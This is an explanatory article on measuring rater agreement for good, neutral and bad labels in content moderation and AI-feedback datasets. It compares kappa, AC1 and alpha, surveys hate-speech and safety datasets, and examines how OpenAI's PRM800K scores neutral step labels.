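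If one rater gives every comment the same label, kappa is zero because observed agreement equals chance agreement. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media. If both raters give every comment that same label, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined, as *ragR* (2026) notes. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed in all 14 cases. With perfect agreement, kappa is either 1 or undefined, so the reported zero probably comes from how software handled the division.

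A small calculation shows how to interpret the paradox. Suppose two raters each give a comment its correct label 90% of the time and each of the two wrong labels 5% of the time, with independent mistakes. They label one set in which good, neutral and bad comments are equally common, and another in which 95% of comments are good, 3% neutral and 2% bad. The last column describes two people who pick labels at random in the proportions 95, 3 and 2 without reading the comments.

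| | Careful raters, equal mix | Careful raters, mostly good | Random labels, mostly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "bad" | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| "Bad" labels that are correct | 90% | 27% | 2% |

The careful raters are equally accurate in both sets, but their kappa drops from 0.72 to 0.27. The lower kappa seems misleading as a measure of the raters' competence, but it is useful to anyone training a classifier on the labels, because most of the "bad" labels in the second set are wrong. Only 2% of the comments in that set are bad, so occasional mistakes about the other 98% outnumber them.

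AC1, by contrast, gives its highest score to the people who read nothing. Vach and Gerke (2023) make this objection in general form in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that for two labels, the quantity Gwet calls chance agreement equals the *disagreement* expected between independent raters, so AC1 rises as one label comes to dominate. In one of their examples, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. This is the lowest agreement those frequencies allow, but AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

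Gwet's evidence for AC1 is a simulation in which 95% of cases had the trait. On average, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 60%, while AC1 underestimated it by at most about 2%. But Vach and Gerke point out that Gwet defined "true reliability" using the same model of guessing he used to derive AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer.

The two sides disagree about what raters do when they don't know. Gwet's model fits if they pick evenly among the labels. But a hurried moderator seems more likely to default to "good", which raises AC1 without adding information. James notes that tight deadlines can encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement. AC1 therefore shouldn't be the only agreement measure used for moderation labels. A coefficient with a fixed baseline that treats all labels as equally likely has the same weakness, giving 0.64 for the example table and 0.86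 for the people who read nothing.

Agreement per label is more useful than a new coefficient. For each label, it is twice the number of comments on which both raters used it, divided by the total number of times they used it:

- good: 2 × 60/(70 + 67) = 0.88
- neutral: 2 × 8/(18 + 19) = 0.43
- bad: 2 × 8/(12 + 14) = 0.62

If one rater calls a comment neutral, there is a 43% chance that the other does too. The overall coefficients don't show that agreement is weakest on the middle label. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at results for each label, and they show that the overall coefficient in their framework is a weighted average of the coefficients for single labels. The same is true of kappa in the example, which is 0.61 for good against the rest, 0.30 for neutral and 0.56 for bad. The overall 0.50 averages these with weights of about 45%, 31% and 24%. Rarer labels count less in the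 average, which is a problem when the rare label is the one that matters.

Per-label agreement has no correction for chance, so it needs to be reported with the label frequencies. Publishing the whole three-by-three table solves that problem. The table has only nine numbers, and readers can use it to calculate any of these coefficients with their own weights.

### More than two raters, and missing labels

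Moderation projects often collect three, five or more labels per comment. Fleiss' kappa handles these by counting pairs of raters. If N raters label a comment and n_j of them choose label j, the share of pairs that agree is

P = Σ n_j(n_j − 1)/(N(N − 1))

If five raters give a comment three good labels, one neutral and one bad, the share of rater pairs that agree is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. The average of this share over all comments is the observed agreement, p_o. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum of the squared proportions of each label across all raters. Fleiss' kappa combines the two in the same way as Cohen's kappa, as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). With two raters, however, the result is Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa (Gwet, 2020, *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*).

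Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the labels, so a comment with three good and two neutral labels gets the same agreement score, 0.4, as one with three good and two bad labels. According to James, it also needs the same number of labels for every comment, which is hard to arrange when moderators work in shifts or users vote as they please.

Alpha avoids both problems. If a comment has m labels, each pair enters the coincidence matrix with weight 1/(m − 1), so each label counts once regardless of how many others it is paired with. For example, a comment with five labels adds five to the matrix's total. Alpha excludes comments with a single label because there is nothing to compare it with.

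This makes it possible to calculate alpha when labels are missing, but it doesn't account for why they are missing. If moderators skip the comments they find hard, the remaining labels come from easier comments and alpha will be too high. The same happens if researchers treat "can't tell" answers as blanks. They can guard against this by reporting how often each rater left a comment blank, and by calculating agreement a second time with "can't tell" as a separate, unordered category.

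### How precise the number is

A coefficient calculated from 100 comments is an estimate, and another 100 comments from the same platform would give a different one. In the example, the standard large-sample formula gives kappa a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.66. The interval for quadratic kappa is roughly 0.52 to 0.83. With 1,000 comments in the same proportions, the interval for kappa would narrow to 0.45 to 0.55.

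Agreement estimates for rare labels are less certain because they are based on only a small part of the sample. The 0.62 for "bad" is based on the 18 comments that at least one rater called bad. A team that wants to know how well its raters recognise threats needs either a very large random sample or a second sample with extra threats. It should report the second sample separately, since a different mix of comments changes kappa, alpha and AC1 even when the raters stay the same.

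Software can also produce the wrong interval. Gwet found that many researchers calculate intervals for Fleiss' kappa with a standard error from 1979 that assumes raters agree only by chance. This standard error can be used to test whether raters agree more than chance would predict, but not to show how precise the kappa estimate is. In simulations with seven raters, five categories and 10 to 50 items, 95% intervals based on it contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for Gwet's corrected formula. The 1979 formula is built into SPSS, a widely used statistics program, so a narrow interval in a published paper may be an artefact of the formula.

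### Cut-offs

Many papers also describe their coefficient with a word, usually one from Landis and Koch, who called kappa values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and above 0.80 almost perfect. They introduced these bands to discuss the multiple sclerosis diagnoses and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

Krippendorff gives stricter advice in his textbook on content analysis. He recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits are also conventions. They suit a researcher whose conclusion depends on each label being right, but they are of little use for judging a dataset whose users will average several labels per comment.

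In the example, the word used to describe agreement depends on the coefficient, so it means little unless the coefficient is named. Agreement between A and B is "moderate" by kappa or linear kappa, and "substantial" by quadratic kappa or AC1. By Krippendorff's standard, the ordinal alpha of 0.65 is too low even for tentative conclusions, while the interval alpha of 0.68 is just high enough for them. Even for kappa alone, the confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial".

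Switching from kappa to AC1 can move the same ratings into a higher category on Landis and Koch's scale. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, found a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder, and noted that the first counts as moderate and the second as substantial. Vach and Gerke argue against applying Landis and Koch's terms to AC1, because they were meant for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events and objects in videos, still uses the scale this way, describing an AC1 of 0.879 for its quality checks as substantial to near-perfect agreement.

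The level of agreement required should depend on how the labels are used. If one "bad" label is enough to remove a post, the platform needs high agreement on that label, which an overall coefficient of 0.80 doesn't guarantee. James cites proposals to replace universal cut-offs with comparisons between repeated rounds of labelling, which show how much agreement a given task allows. If trained moderators reach only 0.60 on sarcastic comments after several rounds with improved instructions, a new team that reaches 0.58 is doing about as well as can be expected.

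### What averaging several raters gains

The coefficients so far describe a single rater's label. When a model learns from the average of several labels, the reliability of that average matters more, and it is higher. If single ratings have reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as

r_k = k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

If a single rating has reliability r = 0.45, then 45% of the variation in single ratings reflects real differences between comments and 55% is error. Averaging five independent ratings doesn't change the variation from real differences, but it divides the error variation by five, to 11%. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.45/(0.45 + 0.11) = 0.80.

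| Raters per comment | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.90 |

The first few raters help most. Going from one rater to five adds 0.35 to reliability, and six more add another 0.10. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) collected human grades of AI answers on a scale from 0 to 4. A single annotator's grades had an alpha of 0.571, below Krippendorff's lower limit, but the panel averages had a reliability of 0.802, about what the formula predicts for three annotators.

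The formula applies to averages of numbers, so three-level labels must first be coded as numbers, with the assumptions that involves. Percent agreement can't serve as r, because it includes agreement by chance. With equally spaced codes, quadratic kappa or interval alpha is a reasonable choice for r. Putting the example's 0.67 into the formula gives 0.81 for the average of A's and B's labels. The reliability of a majority vote needs a separate calculation, because a majority vote is not an average.

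The raters' errors must also be independent. Suppose r = 0.45 was measured with raters working alone, but the five panel raters can see each other's labels, so their errors correlate at 0.3. The average of their labels then has a reliability of 0.65 instead of 0.80, and adding more raters could not raise it above 0.73.

Errors that raters share, such as the misjudgments of dialect in the tweet study by Sap and colleagues, count as agreement in every coefficient, and averaging the ratings does not remove them. Raters from different backgrounds are less likely to share an error, though including them may lower the measured agreement.

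### What to report

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative calculation. For three-level labels, a useful report would contain:

- how the researchers chose the comments, and whether they added extra reported or borderline ones
- how many raters labelled each comment, what training they had and whether they worked independently
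- the full table of label pairs, or the coincidence matrix if there were more than two raters
- how often each rater used each label, left a comment blank or chose "can't tell"
- percent agreement overall and for each label, with the middle label shown separately
- one chance-corrected coefficient, with its exact version, its weights and a confidence interval
- the reliability of whatever the model will learn from, if that is an average or a vote.

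For the invented example, most of this fits into a few sentences: "Two trained moderators independently labelled 100 comments drawn at random from one week of posts, and agreed on 76%. Agreement was 0.88 for good, 0.43 for neutral and 0.62 for bad. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which we chose beforehand, was 0.67 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.83), and unweighted kappa was 0.50. Both moderators labelled every comment. The full table is in the appendix."

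## How far raters agree in moderation datasets

Most published moderation datasets report only one agreement coefficient, and some give only a percentage, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. Agreement ranges from moderate to almost none, and it depends heavily on what the raters had to judge.

### Hateful, offensive or neither

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, set a pattern that later datasets copied. They sampled about 25,000 tweets containing words from a list of hate terms. At least three crowdworkers on CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the majority label became final. These labels correspond roughly to bad, neutral and good, although the middle one means objectionable language, not indifference.

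The paper's only agreement figure is CrowdFlower's score of 92%, which isn't corrected for chance. The vote counts suggest weaker agreement. All the workers agreed on about 66% of tweets and two out of three agreed on nearly all the rest, so two workers labelling the same tweet agreed about 77% of the time. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, reports that 77.4% of the final labels were offensive, 16.8% neither and 5.8% hateful. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 63% of the time, so Fleiss' kappa is roughly 0.37.

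Agreement was weakest on hate speech, the most serious label. A majority of workers gave that label to 5% of tweets, but the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%, or about a quarter of those tweets. For the other two labels, about 70% of the majority decisions were unanimous.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same labels (hateful, offensive and normal) for 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 for the same dataset, perhaps because it used a different version of alpha or set of posts. The three workers each chose a different label on 919 posts, or 4.6%. If they had labelled at random in the dataset's proportions, this would have happened on about 21% of posts.

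Mathew and colleagues excluded those 919 posts from their analysis, and Davidson and colleagues also dropped tweets without a majority label. A classifier built from the remaining data is neither trained nor tested on the most disputed posts.

Researchers have also disagreed about where the middle label belongs when three labels are reduced to two. *HateCheck* merged "offensive" with "neither" and called both non-hateful. Mathew and colleagues, when testing models for bias, merged "offensive" with "hateful" and called both toxic.

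### Safety ratings with an "unsure" option

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item. They had 123 US raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A rater's overall judgement was unsafe if they gave at least one "yes", and unsure if they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure".

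After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, just over 60% of the overall judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The 6% understates how often raters had doubts, because a single "yes" overrides any number of "unsure" answers. The middle label, "unsure", records doubt rather than moderate harm. In-house experts rated the degree of harm separately, on a scale that included "debatable" and "moderate".

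Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within groups of raters instead of relying on one overall coefficient. They also compared the crowd's majority label with a safety expert's label, which five other experts had checked. The two labels differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. Majority voting may explain part of this imbalance. If 45 of 104 raters call a conversation unsafe and the rest call it safe, the majority label is "safe" and leaves out the 45 unsafe ratings.

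### Does this comment need moderation?

Raters agree more when they check a comment against a specific written rule. For *HateModerate* (2023), annotators judged whether examples matched particular moderation guidelines. They agreed on 89.6% of the hateful examples and 91.2% of the non-hateful ones, but alpha was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the non-hateful ones. If those percentages count pairs of labels, alpha's formula implies that the most common label made up about 88% of labels in the hateful set and about 64% in the non-hateful set. The gap in alpha therefore comes mainly from the label frequencies, as in the kappa paradox.

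Raters barely agree when the question is broad. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) asked raters whether each of 225 comments from discussion sites needed moderation, which included keeping a discussion on topic or helping a user improve a comment. Five experts with professional or research experience of moderation had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.055. An average of about 6.5 trained crowdworkers also judged each comment, and their kappa averaged 0.06 across nine batches, ranging from −0.095 to 0.221. The experts wanted to intervene on fewer than 30% of comments, while some crowdworkers wanted to intervene on up to 90%.

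In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how users, an AI system and professional moderators judged ten real comments from the news site AOL. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private information. In a survey, 863 registered users chose whether to keep or remove each one. The platform's AI system had already published each comment pending a check or held it for approval, and a professional moderator had approved or blocked it. Users agreed with the AI on 64.7% of decisions (kappa 0.19) and with the professionals on 54.3% (kappa 0.09).

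For comparison, two randomly chosen users would agree about 60% of the time, a kappa of about 0.11, based on the share of users who would have kept each comment. No fixed set of ten decisions could have matched users more than 67% of the time. The AI came close to that limit, but publishing every comment would have come closer, at 66%, because users kept about two thirds of the comments. With only ten comments, a different selection could easily change the ranking.

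| Study | Labels | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | hate speech, offensive, neither | 3 or more crowdworkers per tweet | platform score 92%; kappa about 0.37 from vote counts |
| Mathew and colleagues | hateful, offensive, normal | 3 crowdworkers per post | alpha 0.46 |
| Aroyo and colleagues | safe, unsure, unsafe | 104 US raters and an expert | crowd majority matched expert on 66% |
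| *HateModerate* | matches guideline or not | annotators | alpha 0.52 (hateful), 0.81 (non-hateful) |
| Vecchi and colleagues | needs moderation or not | 5 experts | kappa 0.055 |
| Vecchi and colleagues | needs moderation or not | about 6.5 crowdworkers per comment | kappa −0.095 to 0.221 |
| Barnoy | keep or remove | 863 users against an AI system | 64.7%; kappa 0.19 |
| Barnoy | keep or remove | 863 users against professionals | 54.3%; kappa 0.09 |

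Agreement depends partly on how hard the posts are to judge, so the lower figures in recent work don't mean that raters have got worse. Davidson et al. and Mathew et al. collected posts by searching for offensive words, so many were easy. Most of the comments in Vecchi et al.'s dataset broke no obvious rule, which made them harder to judge.

The last two studies also had no middle label, although many of Barnoy's users seem to have wanted one. In 34.8% of their decisions to keep a comment, or 23% of all their decisions, users gave a reason such as "toxic but not enough to justify removal". On a two-label scale, these decisions count as approval, just like decisions to keep a harmless comment.

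### Why conflicts gather around the middle label

The size of a disagreement matters as much as how often it occurs, and the clearest figures on size come from outside moderation. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares labels from two groups, trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public. For each of 209 pairs of chatbot answers, both groups labelled the first answer as better than the second, the same or worse. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite labels on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, only one group chose "same", so the middle label was involved in 85% of the disagreements.

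Disagreements often involve Neutral partly because most of the possible conflicting pairs include it. Two raters choosing among three labels can produce nine combinations. Three are agreements, four pair Neutral with Good or Bad, and two pair Good with Bad. Even if raters labelled at random, with all labels equally likely, two thirds of their disagreements would therefore involve Neutral.

The rest comes from how people use an ordered scale. Suppose raters sense the severity of a comment on a scale from 0 to 10 and call anything between 4 and 6 neutral. If their impressions never differ by more than one point, they can disagree about good and neutral, or about neutral and bad, but never about good and bad, because that would take a difference of more than two points. Neutral also has two boundaries, while good and bad have one each, so a small difference in strictness can move a comment into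 or out of neutral from either direction.

Yan and colleagues' figures fit this account. Leaving out the "same" labels raised agreement to 77%. If the 77% covers only the items that one group had called better or worse, the other group repeated a "same" label only about 54% of the time. But the items covered subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics, and moderation may produce more opposite labels, because a joke between friends can look like a threat to an outsider.

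Moderators also see a disproportionate number of borderline comments. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) analysed more than two years of moderators' actions in 49 Reddit communities. Approved comments were more like removed comments than like unreviewed ones, and both approved and removed comments had high toxicity and frequent insults. Some comments had received contrasting actions, such as a removal followed by an approval. In some of these cases a person had overruled a bot, and in others the comment was at the edge of what the community allowed.

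This makes it risky to use unreviewed comments as examples of "good". Samory found that classifiers trained to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones would remove more than half of what moderators had approved. The classifiers had learned to recognise heated language, but the moderators had to decide which heated comments were acceptable.

### Carelessness, vague rules, missing context and values

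**Carelessness** is the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce. In one tweet in Davidson and colleagues' data, a user asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Redskins football team. The tweet's final label was hate speech, although the user was objecting to racism. Davidson and colleagues suspect that workers skimmed such tweets for offensive words. To screen out careless workers, Mathew and colleagues ran a pilot with 621 people and kept 253. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Those checks are safer than removing raters who often disagree with the majority, which would also remove careful people with unusual views.

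**Vague rules** lead even careful raters to disagree. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech to include language intended to insult the members of a group, which is hard to distinguish from language that is merely offensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) measured how much clearer instructions can help. Three annotators judged whether each of two AI answers about an image was correct, and whether the first answer was better, about the same or worse. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked answers down over ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions told them to look for major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as one.

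"Non-disagreement" on the comparisons then rose from 0.63 to 0.75, and unanimity on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. "Non-disagreement" probably means that no annotator preferred the first answer while another preferred the second. It is unlikely to mean only that the three annotators didn't all give different labels, since random labelling would achieve that 78% of the time. On the first reading, random labelling would score 0.56, so the initial 0.63 was low, and at 0.75 annotators still conflicted on a quarter of the comparisons.

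Annotators also agreed more partly because the new instructions changed the question. They stopped judging small flaws, which is an improvement only if those flaws don't matter. Yasunaga and colleagues then discarded comparisons where annotators gave three different labels or most chose "about the same", so the finished benchmark has no middle label. Annotators for *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, marked which words made a post hateful. Their agreement also rose after they attended extra guidance sessions and redid their work.

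**Missing context** can divide raters who understand the rules equally well. Barnoy's users saw only the text of each comment, without the article, the thread or the author's name. They cited uncertainty about context in only 1.5% of their decisions to keep a comment, but people who guess at missing context may not notice that they are guessing. Barnoy cites earlier research in which showing annotators the conversation made hate speech labels more consistent. However, Vecchi and colleagues found almost no agreement even when they showed raters the topic and, where available, the preceding comment.

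Careful raters with clear rules and the full thread can still disagree because their **values** differ. In Barnoy's survey, 7.8% of decisions to keep a comment rested on free speech or opposition to censorship. These users may have agreed with the professionals about what a comment meant and still opposed removing it. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) found extensive disagreement among human and machine moderators over comments on political news and social issues. Neither people nor language models could predict what raters with other political leanings would find offensive.

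Raters can also agree because they share the same values. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist language as only offensive.

### What a rater's identity predicts

Goyal and colleagues found that raters from different groups gave somewhat different toxicity ratings, and Aroyo and colleagues found differences in how much members of each group agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most when agreement was measured by a standard reliability coefficient, but White raters agreed most when it was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

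Demographics are much worse at predicting what one person will do. In Barnoy's data, age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site together explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in whether a user sided more with the AI or with the professionals. Vecchi and colleagues found that no single background variable substantially improved their predictions of when crowdworkers would intervene. These results are compatible with group differences, because with enough ratings researchers can detect a small gap between group averages even when people within each group vary far more.

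Experience and attitudes mattered more, mostly in combination with features of the comment. People who took part in online discussions reacted more strongly to inappropriate comments than people who only read the discussions. Crowdworkers with moderation experience were less likely to intervene over misinformation. Crowdworkers also disagreed about users who correct other users' behaviour, which some saw as helpful and others as a reason to intervene.

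Differences in individual strictness were larger still. After Vecchi and colleagues accounted for how crowdworkers had rated each comment's tone, accuracy and other qualities, the identity of the worker explained 54% of the remaining variation in their decisions. The identity of the comment explained only 1%, because the ratings had already accounted for most differences between comments. A team with one strict and one lenient person from every demographic group will therefore still disagree often. Recruiting from several groups is still worthwhile because it helps guard against shared errors.

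### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that most items have a correct label and that some raters miss it. The *HateXplain* dataset gives this view some support. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained a classifier on it and found that 597 of its 1,922 test predictions contradicted the human labels. Two specialists reviewed these cases and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and the boundary between offensive and hateful was inconsistent.

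That is 17% of the test set, a substantial error rate if the specialists were right. However, they reviewed only cases where the model and the label differed, so they would have missed any labeling error that the model reproduced. Their verdicts are also just two more opinions on a question raters had already disagreed about.

Aroyo et al., Vecchi et al. and Muscato et al. argue instead that people can reasonably differ over what is harmful, and that a single label hides the minority's view. This matters most when the minority is the people a comment attacks, whom the majority may not understand. Both sides qualify their positions. Aroyo et al. removed careless raters and say researchers need better ways to separate sincere differences from error. Muscato et al. also accept that some disagreement comes from mistakes and unreliable annotators.

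Muscato and colleagues tested whether keeping raters' disagreement in the labels helps a classifier. They trained models on *HateXplain* with either the majority label or a soft label, which gives the share of raters who chose each label. With one training method, soft labels raised a score for how closely the model's probabilities matched the raters' distribution from 0.644 to 0.702, but ordinary accuracy fell from 69.6% to 68.7%. With another method, soft labels lowered the match score from 0.688 to 0.655, and accuracy stayed at 70.4%. The experiment doesn't settle whether soft labels are better, because the soft-label models also differed in how they handled the words that raters had highlighted, and each model was trained with a single random seed.

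A soft label from three raters is also imprecise. If half of all possible raters would call a comment bad, the share among three raters has a standard error of 29 percentage points. With 104 raters, the number Aroyo and colleagues used, it is 5 points. At three raters per item, a model trained on soft labels learns a good deal of sampling noise along with any real disagreement.

Whether to remove a disagreement should depend on its cause, which a team can test for. It can ask the same raters again some weeks later, since careless labels are more likely to change than considered ones. It can also clarify the rule or show raters the thread and see which conflicts disappear. Those that remain are mostly differences of judgement, which more labelling won't resolve. The platform then has to decide in its moderation rules whose judgement counts.

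### One comment, five labels

Suppose five raters label one comment good, good, neutral, bad and bad, and all five label another comment neutral. The table shows the results of four ways to combine the labels for each comment.

| Method | Good, good, neutral, bad, bad | Five neutral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | no winner | neutral |
| Median | neutral | neutral |
| Average, with 1, 0 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
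| Soft label (good, neutral, bad) | 40%, 20%, 40% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

If five raters split two good, one neutral and two bad, no label wins a majority vote, and the team must drop the comment, ask a sixth rater or break the tie some other way. A sixth label of good or bad would decide the vote three to two, but the dataset would then show a clear label for a comment that split the raters almost evenly. The median label is neutral, which only one of the five raters chose.

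The average hides how raters split, as it did for the bypass comment, and it still depends on the numbers chosen for the labels. Storing the standard deviation of the labels with the average would show the split, since it is 0.89 for the divided comment and 0 for the other.

The soft label keeps the split and distinguishes this comment from an ordinary borderline one, such as a comment labelled good, good, good, neutral and neutral. Of the ten pairs among the five raters, two agree, four involve neutral and four pair good with bad. Half of the eight disagreements are therefore between opposite labels, compared with 15% in Yan and colleagues' experiment. That pattern suggests missing context or a clash of values more than a small difference in strictness.

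But the soft label doesn't record who chose each rating or why. The percentages are the same whether the two people who said "bad" belong to the group that the comment mocks or were rushing. They also don't show whether raters who usually disagree have agreed this time. Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts, uses that information to combine ratings.

The platform still has to decide whether to remove the comment. Let L be the loss from leaving up a bad comment and R the loss from removing a good one, and suppose either action is acceptable for a neutral comment. The expected loss is then 0.4L for leaving the comment up and 0.4R for removing it, so the platform should remove it if L is larger than R. A site for children and a site for political debate could reach opposite decisions from the same soft label, whereas a majority label would have led both to the same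 decision.

It costs little more to store every individual label, with an anonymous rater code and any reason given, than to store only the combined result. A team can later calculate a vote, an average or a soft label from those records, but it can't recover the records from any of these.

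## Scoring the neutral label: OpenAI's PRM800K

A team that stores every label still has to decide how to count the neutral ones when it scores a model's output. In 2023, OpenAI published results for counting neutral as good and as bad, using its PRM800K dataset. The dataset covers mathematics rather than moderation, but its three labels are close to good, neutral and bad.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K. A language model wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and raters marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The raters knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They produced about 1.09 million labels. OpenAI excluded labels used for quality control or from tasks that raters could not finish, and trained its reward model on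 the remaining 800,000 or so, which covered 75,000 solutions.

In the main phase, OpenAI selected solutions for raters to label that its current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Of the labelled solutions, 14% reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. One problem was to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's first step restates the task, and the rater marked it neutral. Two steps later, the model wrote 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵, and the rater marked that step negative.

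### Two definitions of neutral

In the main text of the paper, Lightman and colleagues define a neutral label as a sign of ambiguity. A step might be subtly misleading, for example, or technically valid but a poor idea. They allowed the label so that they could decide after training whether to count such steps as positive or negative.

Unlike the main text, the appendix on rater instructions defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, but makes no progress towards the solution. A step that also makes progress is positive, and any other step is negative. Restating the problem is neutral under this definition, although it isn't ambiguous. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text's definition, but a rater following the instructions could easily call it unreasonable and mark it negative.

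The instructions are probably the better guide to what the labels mean, because raters worked from them. The main-phase instructions called the labels Great, Okay and Bad, and described Okay steps as correct but redundant or stalling. Raters also had a separate "unsure" option for steps the instructions didn't cover, but they rarely used it. So most neutral labels in PRM800K should mean "correct, but no progress", and few should mean "I can't tell".

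The boundary between Great and Okay is still blurred. Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the model lists the last digits of 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. The first few lines help because they reveal a repeating pattern, but later ones make no progress. Raters were instructed to switch from Great to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two raters could follow the instructions and still label the line for 2⁸ differently.

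### Quality control, but no agreement figure

Before the main phase, OpenAI had every rater label 30 screening questions and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. It then mixed 10 to 20 check problems into each of the ten rounds of collection and removed raters whose performance dropped too much.

This is a fairly loose filter. If each question counts once, a rater must match the researchers on 23 of 30 to pass, and someone whose true match rate is 65% would pass about one time in eight. Two raters who each match the researchers on exactly 75% of questions, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree with each other on only 56% to 63% of them.

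The checks also provide little evidence about how well raters used the neutral label. Researchers identified the steps a rater could reasonably call incorrect, then tested whether raters marked them as incorrect, so a rater who confused neutral with positive on every solution could still pass.

Lightman and colleagues report no measure of agreement between raters. Anyone could estimate it, though, because OpenAI gave all the raters the same check problems and released the raw labels with an anonymous code for each rater. In an earlier project, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had two raters label 20% of their solutions and dropped the work of raters who agreed poorly with others. Their raters had the easier task of finding the first major mistake, with no middle label.

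*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random and found that one of the two types of reward model it tested was highly sensitive to these errors.

### From step labels to one score

OpenAI's reward model gives each step of a solution a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. To rank whole solutions, OpenAI had to decide whether neutral counts as positive and how to combine the step scores. If neutral counts as positive, a step's score is the probability of positive plus the probability of neutral. Otherwise it is the probability of positive alone. The solution's score is either the product of the step scores or the lowest of them.

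Two invented solutions show that the choice of how to score neutral can reverse a ranking. Solution A has three steps. The first restates the problem and has probabilities of 0.20 for positive, 0.78 for neutral and 0.02 for negative. In the same order, the other two steps have 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Solution B has no restatement, but its two steps have higher probabilities of being negative, with 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 for one and 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 for the other. The last column of the table gives OpenAI's real results.

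| Neutral counts as | Step scores combined by | Solution A | Solution B | Problems solved in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | product | 0.91 | 0.77 | 78.2% |
| positive | minimum | 0.95 | 0.85 | 77.6% |
| negative | product | 0.16 | 0.68 | 77.4% |
| negative | minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 | 77.8% |

OpenAI tested the reward model on 500 problems kept out of training. A model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and OpenAI checked its final answer. Lightman and colleagues adopted the rule in the top row, though they called the differences between the rules minor. They also note that multiplying the step scores slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.82, while twenty have a product of 0.67.

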